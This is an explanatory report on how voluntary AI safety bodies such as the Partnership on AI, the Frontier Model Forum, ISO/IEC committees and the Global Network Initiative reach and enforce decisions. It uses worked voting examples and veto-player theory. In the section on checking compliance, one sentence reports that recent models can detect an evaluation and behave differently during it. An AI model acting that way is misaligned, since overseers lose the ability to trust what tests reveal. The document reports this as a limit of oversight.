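# How voluntary AI safety bodies make decisions and enforce them

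## What voluntary AI safety bodies are and how they decide

A voluntary AI safety body is an organisation in which companies that build artificial intelligence agree, among themselves or with outsiders, on how to develop and release it safely. No law requires a company to join, and a member that dislikes a decision can leave. Much of developers' accepted good practice, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities before release, took shape in these bodies or in joint pledges. The most important members are the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. There are only a few of them, so an agreement that is missing one may not cover the riskiest model.

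No one in a voluntary AI safety body can force a member to obey an order. Decisions depend on some form of consent, so the rules for reaching a decision when members disagree matter a lot.

### Four arrangements that people often confuse

In a multistakeholder body, companies share decisions with civil society, academics and sometimes governments. The main example in AI is the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded in 2016 with more than 100 partner organisations. Its bylaws require equal numbers of company and non-profit directors, according to the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*. The organisation also has a policy committee, which advises but does not make decisions. When it was announced in *The AI Community Must Align on Safety*, the committee included people from Microsoft, Apple, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the human rights group WITNESS.

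An industry consortium is made up of and governed by companies in the same business. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded one such consortium, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. The Forum recently published a method for scoring jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards) in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* and opened it to public comment until 21 December 2026.

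A technical standards committee writes detailed specifications under a fixed procedure. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, which has a subcommittee that writes AI standards. JTC 1 follows the general ISO/IEC rulebook, the Directives, and its own supplement to them (ISO/IEC, 2024). The voting members are national standards bodies, one per country. Company engineers take part as experts appointed by these bodies and formally act in a personal capacity.

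Companies also sign one-off commitments that have no body behind them. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which have no board, no secretariat and no procedure for members to amend them. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, classes frontier laboratories' voluntary commitments as self-governance and argues that they are the mechanism actually operating for the most capable AI systems. A one-off pledge has no formal decision rule, but in effect it requires unanimity, because the text can contain only what every signatory is willing to sign.

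A self-regulatory organisation may soon join these types. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the planned authority is modelled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American brokers under government supervision.

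### One proposal under six decision rules

To compare decision rules, suppose a body has twelve members: six frontier developers, three civil society groups and three universities. Someone proposes that no member should release a new frontier model until an outside tester has examined it for 30 days. Eleven members are in favour, but one developer, Arden, objects.

The proposal is similar to real ones. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested that laboratories voluntarily give models to a standards body for review up to 30 days before release, as TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reported.

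Under unanimity, nothing passes unless every member agrees, so Arden's objection alone blocks the test. The other eleven will usually ask what Arden could accept, and they may cut the 30 days to ten or replace them with "a reasonable period where feasible". The member with the strongest objection therefore has the most influence over the wording, however good or bad its reasons are.

Consensus is a looser standard. ISO/IEC (2026) define it as general agreement, without sustained opposition on a substantial issue from any important part of the interests concerned, after a process that tries to take every view into account and reconcile the arguments. They add in a note that consensus need not imply unanimity. Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), an entry in the IEC's dictionary, takes the same words from a 2004 guide. Mark Nottingham, an engineer who has long worked on internet standards, points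 to nearly identical wording in the European Union's standardisation regulation and a similar idea in the US government's guidance on standards.

The effect on Arden would depend on the chair, because the committee's leadership decides case by case whether an objector is an "important part" of the interests concerned. One developer out of six might not qualify, though it might if half the world used its model. If the leadership decides the objector is not important enough, it records the objection and carries on. Otherwise it must try in good faith to resolve the objection, but it does not have to succeed. According to ISO/IEC, "a sustained opposition is not akin to a right to veto". Arden could then appeal. The definition of consensus requires that there be no such opposition, yet the procedure lets the leadership go forward in spite of it. In practice, this tension gives the chair a good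 deal of discretion.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, uses a variant called rough consensus. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014), also known as RFC 7282, gives the fullest account. It describes principles but is not binding, and Resnick admits that many current IETF practices depart from them. His central claim is that the group must answer each objection but need not accommodate it. He advises chairs to ask whether anyone cannot live with option A, and why, rather than whether everyone is happy with it, because somebody always prefers option B. The group then examines the reason. If it concludes that the problem is not worth fixing, the chair can declare rough consensus over the objector's protest, and the objector can appeal.

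The number of supporters matters little under this method. Resnick imagines a hundred participants who endorse a protocol and a few who warn that it will congest the network. If nobody addresses the warning, the group does not have even rough consensus. He also imagines a dissatisfied engineer who recruits a hundred colleagues to post messages of support. If they have nothing new to say about a point the group has already answered, the chair may still find rough consensus against them. The IETF works this way partly because it has participants but no members, so nobody could say who would have a vote.

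Arden's reason for objecting to the 30-day test therefore matters a great deal. If it argues that the tester's computers are not secure enough to hold an unreleased model, that is a technical objection, and the other eleven members have no consensus if they ignore it. They could answer it by having the tester work on Arden's own machines, or by showing that the risk is small. If Arden instead says a month's delay would make it lose customers, the others might reply that every member bears the same delay, but that reply fails if a rival outside the body bears none. Rough consensus developed around engineering questions, where people can usually tell whether someone has answered an objection. It is less clear how a chair should judge an objection about market share.

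Under a supermajority rule, a vote count decides the outcome instead of the chair's judgement. Once an ISO or IEC draft leaves its committee, the national bodies vote on it. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members (the countries that take an active part in that committee) are in favour and no more than one-quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count.

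If only participating members vote, the second condition raises the real threshold from two-thirds to three-quarters. A draft with 16 votes for and 8 against meets the two-thirds requirement but still fails, because a third of the votes are negative, more than the quarter allowed. It passes only if other countries add at least eight votes in favour, which brings the negatives down to 8 out of 32.

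If the invented body used these thresholds, the 30-day test would pass by eleven votes to one. Arden would need three allies to block it, because a proposal can pass with three of the twelve votes against it, which is exactly a quarter, but not with four.

Voting by constituency counts each group of members separately. A body might require a majority among developers, a majority among civil society groups and a majority among universities. Arden alone still loses, because the other five developers are in favour. But if two of them joined Arden, the developers would tie three to three and the test would be stopped, even though the same proposal would have passed nine to three under the supermajority rule. Voting by constituency protects each group by letting it block what the others want, so a few members of one group can stop a proposal that everyone else supports.

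Voting groups can be based on membership class rather than shared interests. The bylaws of the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, divide members into platinum, gold and silver classes that vote only on matters expressly reserved to them. Associate members do not vote on these matters. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), a related body for open standards on AI agents, has gold and silver tiers among its 146 members, but its announcement of them contains no voting rule.

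Finally, members may leave the decision to a chair or a board, but a board needs a decision rule too. If each member has one director, Arden has a seat on the board and the earlier problems return. If most directors are independent, as in the Hassabis proposal, people with no model to release can outvote Arden. The Partnership on AI's directors approve its overall strategy but, according to the Partnership, do not determine the substance of individual projects. Arden's director therefore could not remove the 30 days from a Partnership recommendation, but Arden would not have to follow it.

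### Formal vetoes and practical ones

Under five of these six rules, the body can adopt the test over Arden's objection, but no one can make Arden delay the release of its model.

A formal veto comes from the rules. Unanimity gives one to every member, and constituency voting gives one to any group that can withhold its majority. A practical veto comes from the body's need for a particular member. If Arden trains the most capable model in the field and threatens to leave, the others may decide that a ten-day test with Arden is better than a 30-day test without it. They may well be right, because a test that excludes the most capable model misses much of the danger.

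A funder has similar leverage. Fees from member firms fund the Frontier Model Forum, according to its page *Our mission*, and its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists operating revenue of $3 million for the 2025 financial year. The report does not give each firm's share, but if the six members paid equally, each would contribute $500,000. That sum would be trivial for a large AI company, but the Forum would lose a sixth of its income if one left. The criteria in the Forum's *Membership* reduce this threat by requiring firms to commit to funding its work for at least three years.

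The Partnership on AI also protects itself by taking its primary corporate funding as general support, which donors cannot earmark for a project. This makes it harder for a donor to buy a particular result. But companies contribute annually, so a company can still decline to give the next year.

Formal vetoes usually leave a trace, since someone has to vote no or ask for the minutes to record an objection, but a practical veto can stop a proposal before it reaches the agenda. Resnick describes a related failure, which he calls capitulation, where people who still think a proposal is seriously flawed tire and stop arguing, and the chair mistakes their silence for agreement. The same can happen to a majority that fears losing an important member. Outsiders can't tell whether a body agreed on ten days because that was enough or because it feared Arden would leave. This makes it hard to measure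 how often practical vetoes decide outcomes, and published decision rules are a poor guide.

### Where an agreed practice can fail

The 30-day test requires more than a vote in favour. It could fail at seven points: the agenda, the text, adoption, implementation, checking, sanction and exit. A hierarchical directive, meaning a binding order from an authority, would affect each point, though not equally.

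A proposal on external testing may never reach the agenda. Under ISO/IEC rules, two-thirds of the participating members who vote must approve new work, and at least four must promise experts, or five in committees of 17 or more. A widely supported proposal can therefore fail because too few countries offer people to write the standard. A government could instead require the body to take up external testing by a certain date.

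Drafting may then weaken the text. ISO and IEC committees circulate successive drafts until the chair finds consensus or the committee abandons the project. If technical disputes drag on, they may publish a lesser document, called a Technical Specification, in the meantime. An authority with the power to issue orders could write "30 days" itself. It could also announce that it will do so if the members fail to agree, which might be enough to get them to agree.

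Adoption is a member's formal acceptance of the practice, which goes further than publicly supporting it. When the Frontier Model Forum released its jailbreak framework, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI each issued a statement of support, but none of the statements commits the company to rating its own jailbreaks by the framework. The release has no statement from Meta, the sixth member, but that alone is weak evidence of anything. A directive does not need adoption because it binds the company whether or not the company has accepted the practice.

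During implementation, the company has to change what its staff do. Arden might adopt the test in good faith but then give the tester an early version of the model, or access without the tools that customers will have. An order makes this a breach of duty rather than just a broken promise, and gives Arden staff who want to run the test properly a stronger argument for time and money, but it does not create competent testers.

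Checking requires someone with access. Rost borrows a definition of accountability in which an overseer can see what the company did, make it justify itself, and impose consequences. A voluntary body sees only what its members choose to show, while an authority can demand records. Rost notes that recent models can detect an evaluation and behave differently during it, so even compulsory access would not settle whether the 30 days had revealed anything useful.

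Voluntary bodies differ most clearly from regulators in the sanctions they can impose. A voluntary body can withhold benefits that only members receive. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, might withhold access to the arrangement described in its *FMF Information Sharing*, under which member firms have exchanged information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities since March 2025. By contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration has undisputed legal power to recall a medical device or withdraw its authorisation. Rost rates the agency as strong on accountability, though he says his ratings are one analyst's judgement.

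Finally, a company can leave a voluntary body or never join it. TechCentral described Elon Musk's xAI as the only major frontier laboratory outside the Forum. A directive removes this option within a country's borders, because a company must follow the country's law while it sells there. TechCentral found that Hassabis had not explained how a body based in the United States would compel Chinese developers to submit their models.

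A government can compel a company quickly but may still need somebody to write the standard, which is what voluntary bodies are set up to do. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release its GPT-5.6 model to the public yet, according to press reports summarised in Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. OpenAI's chief executive reportedly told staff in a memo that the government would approve access customer by customer. There was no proposal to negotiate, no vote and no question of adoption. Hashim called the result a de facto licensing regime, which leaves its legal basis open. He welcomed the intervention but complained that the government had not defined a standard for what makes a model safe to release.

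### Who governs the main bodies

The older standards organisations publish their procedures in great detail. The two bodies that deal specifically with AI publish much more about who governs them than about how those people vote.

The Frontier Model Forum's founding statement, *Our purpose*, promised a charter, an executive board and an outside advisory board. An earlier version of *Our mission* still promised a global advisory board, but the current version mentions only the executive director and an operating board of members' representatives. The Forum requires applicants to show that their safety reviews can delay or suspend a model's release, but its published criteria do not cover what happens if a member later stops meeting them.

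The Partnership on AI changed its bylaws to guarantee a balance between for-profit and public-benefit directors and planned to expand its board to 18, according to its announcement, *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board*. The Partnership says its chair is Jatin Aythora of the BBC, who succeeded an Apple research director.

| Body | Who sits on the board | How it decides | Can it expel members? |
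|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Company and non-profit directors in balance | Board approves strategy and new partners, but not project content; no voting rule on its governance page | No rule on its governance page |
| Frontier Model Forum | One representative from each of the six member firms | Executive director leads and the operating board oversees; no voting rule on its governance page or in its annual report | Admission criteria published, with no expulsion rule among them |
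| ISO/IEC committees | National standards bodies vote in committee; a technical management board supervises | Chair judges consensus; drafts then need two-thirds in favour and no more than one-quarter against | Inactive experts lose their place in a working group and cannot return to it for a year |
| IETF working groups | No board of members; each group has a chair | Chair calls rough consensus, subject to appeal | No formal members to expel |

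## The case for consensus among all stakeholders

Supporters of multistakeholder bodies argue that an agreement between companies, civil society and academics is worth the extra time it takes. They say that affected groups know about harms that developers miss, and that companies are more likely to follow rules they helped write. They also believe that rules that commercial rivals and public critics both accept have an authority that a company's own policy lacks.

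### Knowledge, ownership and legitimacy

The argument from knowledge rests on the fact that many harms appear only once people use a product. In November 2020 the Partnership on AI launched a public database of more than 1,000 reports of AI failures. In one entry, police reportedly arrested a social media user after automatic translation turned the user's "good morning" into "attack them". The Partnership's 2020 annual report suggests that product managers search the database before launching a translation service. In 2023 the Partnership applied the same reasoning to policy. It complained that governments too often left important voices out of discussions of AI safety, and it chose the members of its advisory policy committee partly so that they would disagree constructively.

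This argument assumes that affected groups can spare the staff to attend, that companies tell them enough about unreleased products, and that the drafters change the text in response. The argument is also stronger for some harms than for others. A human rights group may well know more than a developer about what a faked video does to its victim. But the developer's own researchers may know the most about whether a new model could help someone attack a power grid, and there may be no past victims to consult.

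The argument from ownership is that helping to negotiate a rule makes it easier for a company to apply it afterwards. An employee who has spent months negotiating the rule can explain it to colleagues, and has already been able to raise the company's practical objections. Michael Spranger of Sony AI, a partner organization, said in the 2020 annual report that the Partnership's approach was "key to driving change in large corporate organizations".

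For this to work, the people who negotiate need influence over the people who build and release products. Microsoft's member of the 2023 policy committee came from its Office of Responsible AI, and Apple's was its senior director of global policy. People in these roles may have that influence, but committee membership does not prove it. Companies that volunteer to write a rule may also be the ones that already meant to follow it, so high compliance among the drafters would not show that drafting the rule caused it.

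The Partnership's work on facial recognition is a good test of the argument from legitimacy. In 2020 the Partnership published a paper explaining how these systems work and distinguishing three tasks: detecting a face, verifying that it belongs to a particular person, and identifying an unknown person. Partnership on AI's release, *Industry and Civil Society Organizations Demystify Facial Recognition Systems* (2020), includes statements from two human rights groups, Amnesty International and Access Now. Amnesty called a shared vocabulary a vital first step towards regulation. Access Now, which later resigned from the Partnership, welcomed the definitions but also demanded "red lines" for areas where nobody should develop or deploy the technology.

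A company that sold facial recognition would have struggled to get either statement for its own glossary. But the two groups had accepted a set of definitions, and they still disagreed with companies about whether and where to use the technology. This kind of legitimacy therefore depends on readers noticing exactly what the critics agreed to, and on the critics having been free to refuse.

### How the Partnership on AI reaches agreement

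A coalition of technology companies, civil society groups and academic institutions set up the Partnership, with multi-year grants from Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google and DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft. By the end of 2020 it had 98 partners in 13 countries: 52 non-profits, 26 academic institutions, 17 companies and three media organisations. About one in six partners was a company, although the bylaws now give companies as many directors as non-profits.

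Much of the work takes place in workshops. The facial recognition paper came out of a series held from September 2019 to January 2020. For a workshop on explainable AI (methods for showing why a model produced a given output), staff divided developers, designers, policymakers and lawyers into groups of five or six and led the discussions. The groups brought their own definitions of "explainability", which were quite similar. Most mentioned the setting in which people use the model, who it affects, the purpose of the explanation, and the need to keep it short enough to digest.

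The Partnership's staff then write up the results. This process is looser than an ISO committee's, and it suits definitions and general advice because a partner that disagrees with a paper loses little by letting it through. Agreement would be harder to reach on a rule that might delay a product.

Partners also do not have to adopt everything the Partnership publishes. Its best-known guidance on AI-generated content has a separate list of supporters who agree to back that document.

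### The synthetic media framework from drafting to use

*PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* is Partnership on AI's framework for responsibly developing, creating and sharing images, video and sound that have been generated or modified, often with AI. The Partnership wrote it after consulting companies, media organisations and civil society groups, according to an article in Business and Industry, and launched it in February 2023.

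Ten organisations backed it at the start. Meedan, a non-profit that makes software for fact-checkers and signed up later, lists them as Adobe, the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, the dating company Bumble, OpenAI, TikTok, WITNESS, and the start-ups Synthesia, D-ID and Respeecher. Google, Meta and Microsoft joined after the launch. The argument from ownership is weaker for these three, at least as supporters, because they signed a text that was already written. As large platforms and developers, they are also among the companies whose compliance matters most.

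Supporters report on their use of the framework through case studies. The background section of the template, Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media Case Study* (2024), requires an organisation to state its size, where it operates, what content it handles, its role in the case and what it hoped to achieve. A question about internal or external tensions over the policy is only suggested. That is a pity, because outsiders would probably learn more from a disagreement between a safety team and a product team than from the company's size.

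The Partnership released the first eleven cases in March 2024, including one it wrote itself, about elections. Adobe described how it built disclosure into Firefly, its image generator. TikTok wrote about its new labels for AI content, and Synthesia about expanding its moderation to prevent misuse. The announcement, Partnership on AI's *PAI Celebrates 1-Year Anniversary of Synthetic Media Framework*, called the cases the first known collection of in-depth case studies on the subject. Partnership on AI's *From Principles to Practices* (2024) draws lessons from them.

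Five more followed in November 2024, from Meta, Microsoft, Thorn, Truepic and researchers at Stanford. They dealt with direct disclosure, meaning labels that viewers can see. The Partnership on AI (2024) said they showed that it is difficult to distinguish AI-edited content from AI-generated content, and to keep audiences from tiring of labels.

Some supporters used their cases to question simple labelling. In Partnership on AI's *How Google's research informed its approach to direct disclosure*, Google recommends prominent labels where deceptive content could do serious harm, but warns that a plain "AI or not" label can make it harder for users to judge whether content is trustworthy. Truepic, which makes image authentication tools, argues in Partnership on AI's *How Truepic used disclosures to help authenticate cultural heritage imagery* that platforms should also mark genuine content.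 Truepic had worked with Microsoft to document more than 500 attacks in Ukraine.

These cases support the argument from knowledge, because people who had tried labelling found problems that a general principle would miss. They are much weaker evidence of compliance, because each supporter writes about its own work, and an account of one decision does not show how often the company follows the framework elsewhere. TikTok could describe a good labelling policy accurately and still fail to label most of the AI videos on its service.

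In June 2025 Partnership on AI turned the work of 18 supporters into recommendations under seven themes. Its *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (2025) states that the themes and recommendations are the Partnership's own and come from a limited sample. Because supporters had supplied the evidence, the Partnership could publish advice without getting all 18 to agree on every line. The drawback is that a supporter can ignore a recommendation without breaking a promise.

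The Partnership has since expanded its advisory work in Europe, where it has more than 20 partners, including those in Britain. In 2025 it held the first meeting of a European Steering Committee, with the BBC and a Brussels think tank as co-hosts. The committee's tasks included settling what Europeans mean by terms such as "sovereign AI" and "AI agents". Partnership on AI's *Global Consensus on AI is Fragmented. PAI has a Plan* describes the organisation as an "honest broker" and argues that technical standards and regional partnerships may succeed where governments cannot agree. For 2026 the Partnership planned to take part in India's AI summit in February and to work with the UN's new scientific panel and its dialogue on AI governance, but neither these plans nor its European work would give it more power over its partners.

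### How the Global Network Initiative checks its members

Human Rights First, an American campaign group, says that where governments are unable or unwilling to regulate, multistakeholder bodies should provide independent assessments as well as principles. It helped establish the Global Network Initiative (GNI), which does both. GNI members commit to principles on freedom of expression and privacy, which cover what a company does when a government demands user data, wants content removed or orders it to restrict communications. Twenty-two members founded GNI in 2008, and it now has more than 100.

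A company assesses itself after its first year, then undergoes an independent assessment every two to three years. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024) sets out the procedure for the independent assessment. The company chooses and pays an assessor, usually a law or consulting firm, from a pool that GNI has accredited. The assessor reads internal documents, interviews staff and reviews the company's policies, then looks at about eight cases to see how those policies worked in practice.

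Civil society groups, investors and academics can propose cases. The company and the assessor make the final choice, but they must explain in the report why they left out any case that these members recommended. According to the Global Network Initiative's *The GNI Principles at Work* (2023), assessors examined 88 cases at eleven companies in the 2021/22 cycle, and 68 of those cases were a response to suggestions from outside the companies. The argument from knowledge applies directly here, because a digital rights group that follows censorship in a country can point the assessor to an episode that the company would rather not discuss.

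The company still has a good deal of control over the assessment. It may draft most of the report, which the assessor must then verify, and the assessor needs its permission to include non-public information. Companies can also withhold material for legal or competitive reasons. GNI's main safeguard is that assessors must state whether they saw enough to carry out the assessment, and in 2021/22 all of them said they had. GNI also bars assessors from taking a job with the company for 12 months afterwards, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Assessment FAQ*.

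GNI's board, rather than the assessor, decides the result of an assessment. Until the latest cycle, only the board reviewed the reports. According to *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment* (Aung, 2025), a task force of members now reads each report and makes an initial finding before the board makes the final one. The assessed company has no vote in the task force. Both the task force and the board ask whether the company is trying in good faith to follow GNI's principles and is getting better at it. A company can therefore meet the standard despite handling a particular government demand badly.

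The Global Network Initiative's *Governance Charter* directs the board to seek consensus first. If the board can't reach consensus, it needs the votes of two-thirds of the full board and at least half of each group of members to rule on a company's compliance, place the company under special review, or expel it. With all 13 seats filled, nine votes satisfy the two-thirds rule, and the minimum from each group is as follows.

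| Group | Seats | Votes needed from the group | Fewest members who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Academics | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Investors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent chair | 1 | No separate requirement | Cannot block alone |

The single investor can therefore stop a company from passing. Four companies can stop an expulsion even if the other nine directors support it. If the company at risk is on the board and has to stand aside, three of the remaining five companies can stop it. Supporters of consensus would say this is right, because the industry would give little weight to a finding that half of it rejects. But it also lets companies protect one of their own, and each of them may want the same protection later.

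A company that does badly in its assessment first gets a corrective plan with measurable goals and a timetable. The board can also place the company under special review for 120 days, and extend the review for as long as the company needs to fix the problem. Finally, the board can expel the company, which may reapply after two years. GNI cannot fine anyone. It publishes the board's finding on each company, but the assessment reports stay confidential unless the board agrees to release them.

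The findings that companies and campaigners have publicised were favourable. Access Now's *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments* reported that all three founding companies, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, complied in the first round. Perault, then a policy director at Facebook, announced that his company had complied in the second. BT passed its first assessment in 2021/22. In another round, which covered eleven companies, the board made only five recommendations, to four of the companies, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. None of these results shows what the board would do with a company that failed. Members may behave well, or the test may be easy to pass, and outsiders have little way to tell which because the reports are confidential.

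According to the Global Network Initiative's *News & Media Releases*, results from the latest assessment cycle go in the annual reports for 2025 and 2026, the first of which came out on 4 November 2026. Two of the companies due for assessment in that cycle have left the initiative. Ranking Digital Rights' *Telecommunications companies* records that Yahoo and MTN, an African telecoms operator, withdrew in early 2026. The timing alone does not show that they left because of the assessments.

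There is some outside evidence on whether GNI members behave differently. Solis, writing for Ranking Digital Rights, which scores companies on what they disclose, found that only three of 12 telecoms companies (MTN, Telefónica and Telenor) published the number of network shutdown demands they received. All three have been GNI members at some point. This fits the argument from ownership, but selection could explain it equally well, because companies that already believe in disclosure have more reason to join. Overall transparency about shutdowns was worse than four years earlier.

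### Does guidance enter law and contracts?

Critics object that these bodies mostly produce guidance, which a company can praise and then ignore. Supporters reply that guidance is an early step toward binding requirements, because lawmakers and corporate buyers need definitions and procedures and may copy ones that companies and their critics have already accepted.

The Partnership's ABOUT ML project, which aims to make documenting machine learning systems normal practice in the industry, is a partial example. According to the 2020 annual report, the National Security Council cited the project in recommendations to Congress as a model for government agencies. But the report links to a different body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise it. Either way, the guidance reached people who advise lawmakers. The recommendations did not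 bind agencies, though, and Congress may not have acted on them.

GNI has written some of its rules into contracts, but the contracts are narrow. Accredited assessors sign an agreement that includes its standards of independence and competence, and GNI can end the agreement if they commit a serious breach. This gives GNI legal leverage over the people who check companies, but it doesn't let users enforce a company's promise to resist improper government demands.

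In GNI's clearest case involving legislation, the law came first. France's duty of vigilance law, which requires large companies to look for human rights risks in their operations, already applied to the telecoms company Orange before Orange's 2021/22 assessment. GNI used that assessment to examine how following its principles could prepare a company to comply with such laws. Its 2024 toolkit also gives assessors guidance on how to take account of regulatory compliance that has already been independently verified. A voluntary assessment may therefore make a binding law easier to follow, which is a more modest claim than that the voluntary rules became the law.

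## The case that vetoes weaken what is agreed

A lawmaker who copies a voluntary body's guidance gets only what its members were willing to accept. Critics of consensus, drawing on economics and political science, argue that this is often much less than most members wanted, because the least willing member can block anything stronger.

### Five parties and one standard

Suppose five parties are negotiating a safety standard on a ten-point scale, where 10 is the strictest. Parties 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 are each named for the standard they want. Between any two standards, each party prefers the one closer to its own number. The current standard is 1, and it stays in force unless the parties agree on a new one.

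This last assumption determines what each party will accept. Party 2 is one point away from the present standard of 1, so it prefers any new standard less than one point away from 2, meaning any between 1 and 3. In general, a party that wants *p* prefers any new standard between 1 and 2*p* − 1 to the present one.

| Party | Distance from the present standard | New standards it prefers to 1 |
|---|---|---|
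| 2 | 1 | Above 1 and below 3 |
| 4 | 3 | Above 1 and below 7 |
| 5 | 4 | Above 1 and below 9 |
| 7 | 6 | Anything above 1 (the formula gives 13, which is off the scale) |
| 9 | 8 | Anything above 1 (the formula gives 17) |

Under unanimity, a proposal needs Party 2's support, so only standards below 3 can replace the present one. If four of the five votes are enough, the others can outvote Party 2 and pass any standard below Party 4's limit of 7. A simple majority needs only three votes, so Parties 5, 7 and 9 can pass any standard below 9.

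A proposal that beats the present standard may still lose to another proposal. Under simple majority, a standard of 5 beats every other proposal because Parties 5, 7 and 9 prefer it to anything lower, and Parties 2, 4 and 5 prefer it to anything higher. If members can keep making proposals, a majority will settle on 5. Under unanimity, the standard can't reach 3, although four of the five parties want at least 4.

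The political scientist George Tsebelis developed this kind of analysis to compare governments. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) defines a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. It shows that fewer proposals can replace the status quo as the required majority grows. The number of vetoes matters less than how far apart their holders' positions are. If Parties 2 and 9 already have vetoes, giving vetoes to the three parties between them does not change what can pass. But if a sixth party that wants only 1.5 joins, the ceiling under unanimity drops from 3 to 2. A body that requires unanimity may therefore have to lower its standards to recruit a reluctant company.

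Who writes the proposal also matters. Tsebelis (2002) argues in *Veto Players* that a drafter who can make a "take it or leave it" offer has the most power when many proposals could pass. Under unanimity, Party 2 would offer a standard of 2 and Party 9 would offer just under 3, so who drafts makes little difference. Under simple majority, their offers could range from 2 to almost 9.

Tsebelis's evidence includes the European Union, where an understanding among governments had made unanimity the norm in the Council of Ministers. The Single European Act of 1987 brought in qualified majority voting. He reports that hundreds of pieces of legislation followed and that Europe completed its single market within five years. But the governments changed the rule partly because they wanted a single market, so the new rule was probably not the only cause.

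### Why a member might still want unanimity

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter available on Econlib, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock consider how many people one member of a group would want to have to agree before the group acts. The member faces two kinds of cost. External costs are the harm from decisions that go against the member's interests. They fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero under unanimity, because the member can refuse anything harmful. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise as more people have to agree. The best rule for the member has the lowest total cost, and Buchanan and Tullock find no general reason why it should be a simple majority.

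Agreement becomes much harder to reach as the voting rule approaches unanimity. A group that needs only some of its members to agree can turn down one who asks for too much and find another. When every member must agree, each has a reason to hold out for more, and Buchanan and Tullock expect the rewards to go to the most stubborn.

Bluffing can therefore make the agreed standard weaker than the five-party model predicts. Suppose Party 2 is absent. Party 4 would then accept any standard below 7, so a strict drafter could get almost 7. But if Party 4 convinces the others that it wants only 2.5, they will think it would refuse anything above 4, and it will get 4, the standard it actually wants.

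The theory also gives developers a legitimate reason to ask for a veto. When a group could take away valuable rights, such as the right to use land in a certain way, members may reasonably accept slow negotiations in return for protection. A rule that delays the release of an expensive model threatens a company in a similar way. Buchanan and Tullock add that unanimity may be practical in a small group, and the Frontier Model Forum has only six members.

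However, they assume that members choose the rule without knowing which side they will be on in later disputes. A frontier developer knows that safety standards will restrict it more than they restrict a university, so its preference for unanimity is weak evidence that unanimity would be good for the whole body. The calculation also leaves out non-members, including anyone whom an unsafe model might harm.

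### How a veto protects a strict standard

The same vetoes can protect a strict standard once it is in force. If the standard is at 7, Parties 2, 4 and 5 are all closer to 5 than to 7, so they can lower it to 5 by majority vote. Under unanimity, either Party 7 or Party 9 can block the change alone. They can also block it together if the rule requires four votes out of five.

| Rule | What can replace a standard of 1 | What can replace a standard of 7 | Standards that no vote can change |
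|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Anything above 1 and below 3 | Nothing | 2 to 9 |
| Four of five | Anything above 1 and below 7 | Nothing | 4 to 7 |
| Simple majority | Anything above 1 and below 9 | Anything above 3 and below 7 | Only 5 |

Vetoes therefore make new standards harder to adopt but protect those that members have already adopted. Tsebelis does not call this good or bad in general, since people who like the status quo will want it to be hard to change. In AI safety, critics tend to focus on adoption because many practices have no agreed standard yet. Protection will matter more when a practice that was easy to follow when members accepted it becomes burdensome.

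Requiring four of the five looks like a good compromise in this example because only one party wants a standard of 2. The parties can move from 1 to almost 7, and then nobody can move them back. If a second party also wanted 2, any four votes would have to include at least one of theirs, and the ceiling would fall to 3 again.

The protection also depends on what happens when members fail to agree. If the standard of 7 expires after two years unless they renew it, and the old standard of 1 then returns, Party 2 regains all its power. The protection also depends on members staying. If Parties 7 and 9 resign, the remaining three can unanimously lower the standard from 7 to 4. Party 2 could also resign and ignore the standard.

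### The walkout from the NTIA talks

In December 2013 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, announced talks on the commercial use of facial recognition. Companies, trade associations and privacy groups were to write a voluntary but enforceable code of conduct, according to NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*. The agency hosted the talks but could not impose a result. Its head, Larry Strickling, said at the start, "We are not regulators," according to Next TV's *NTIA Launches Facial Recognition Standards Process*.

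The main dispute was about consent. Privacy groups wanted an opt-in rule, which would bar companies from adding people to a facial recognition database unless they chose to take part. At one early meeting the participants agreed they were too far apart to start drafting, according to IAPP's *Is a Prior Consent-Based Model Viable for a Voluntary Code of Conduct?*. By June 2015 they still had to decide whether to allow or forbid facial recognition by default, and whether to exempt its use against fraud and theft, as Broadcasting & Cable reported in *NTIA Stakeholders Face Facial Recognition Decisions*.

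That month, after 16 months of talks, all nine privacy advocates who had taken part throughout withdrew. They included the American Civil Liberties Union, the Consumer Federation of America and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. In a joint statement published by EFF (2015), they said that industry participants could not agree on any concrete situation in which a company should need a person's permission. The advocates could not get agreement even on what they considered the bare minimum, which was that people should be able to walk down a public street without unknown companies tracking them and identifying them by name.

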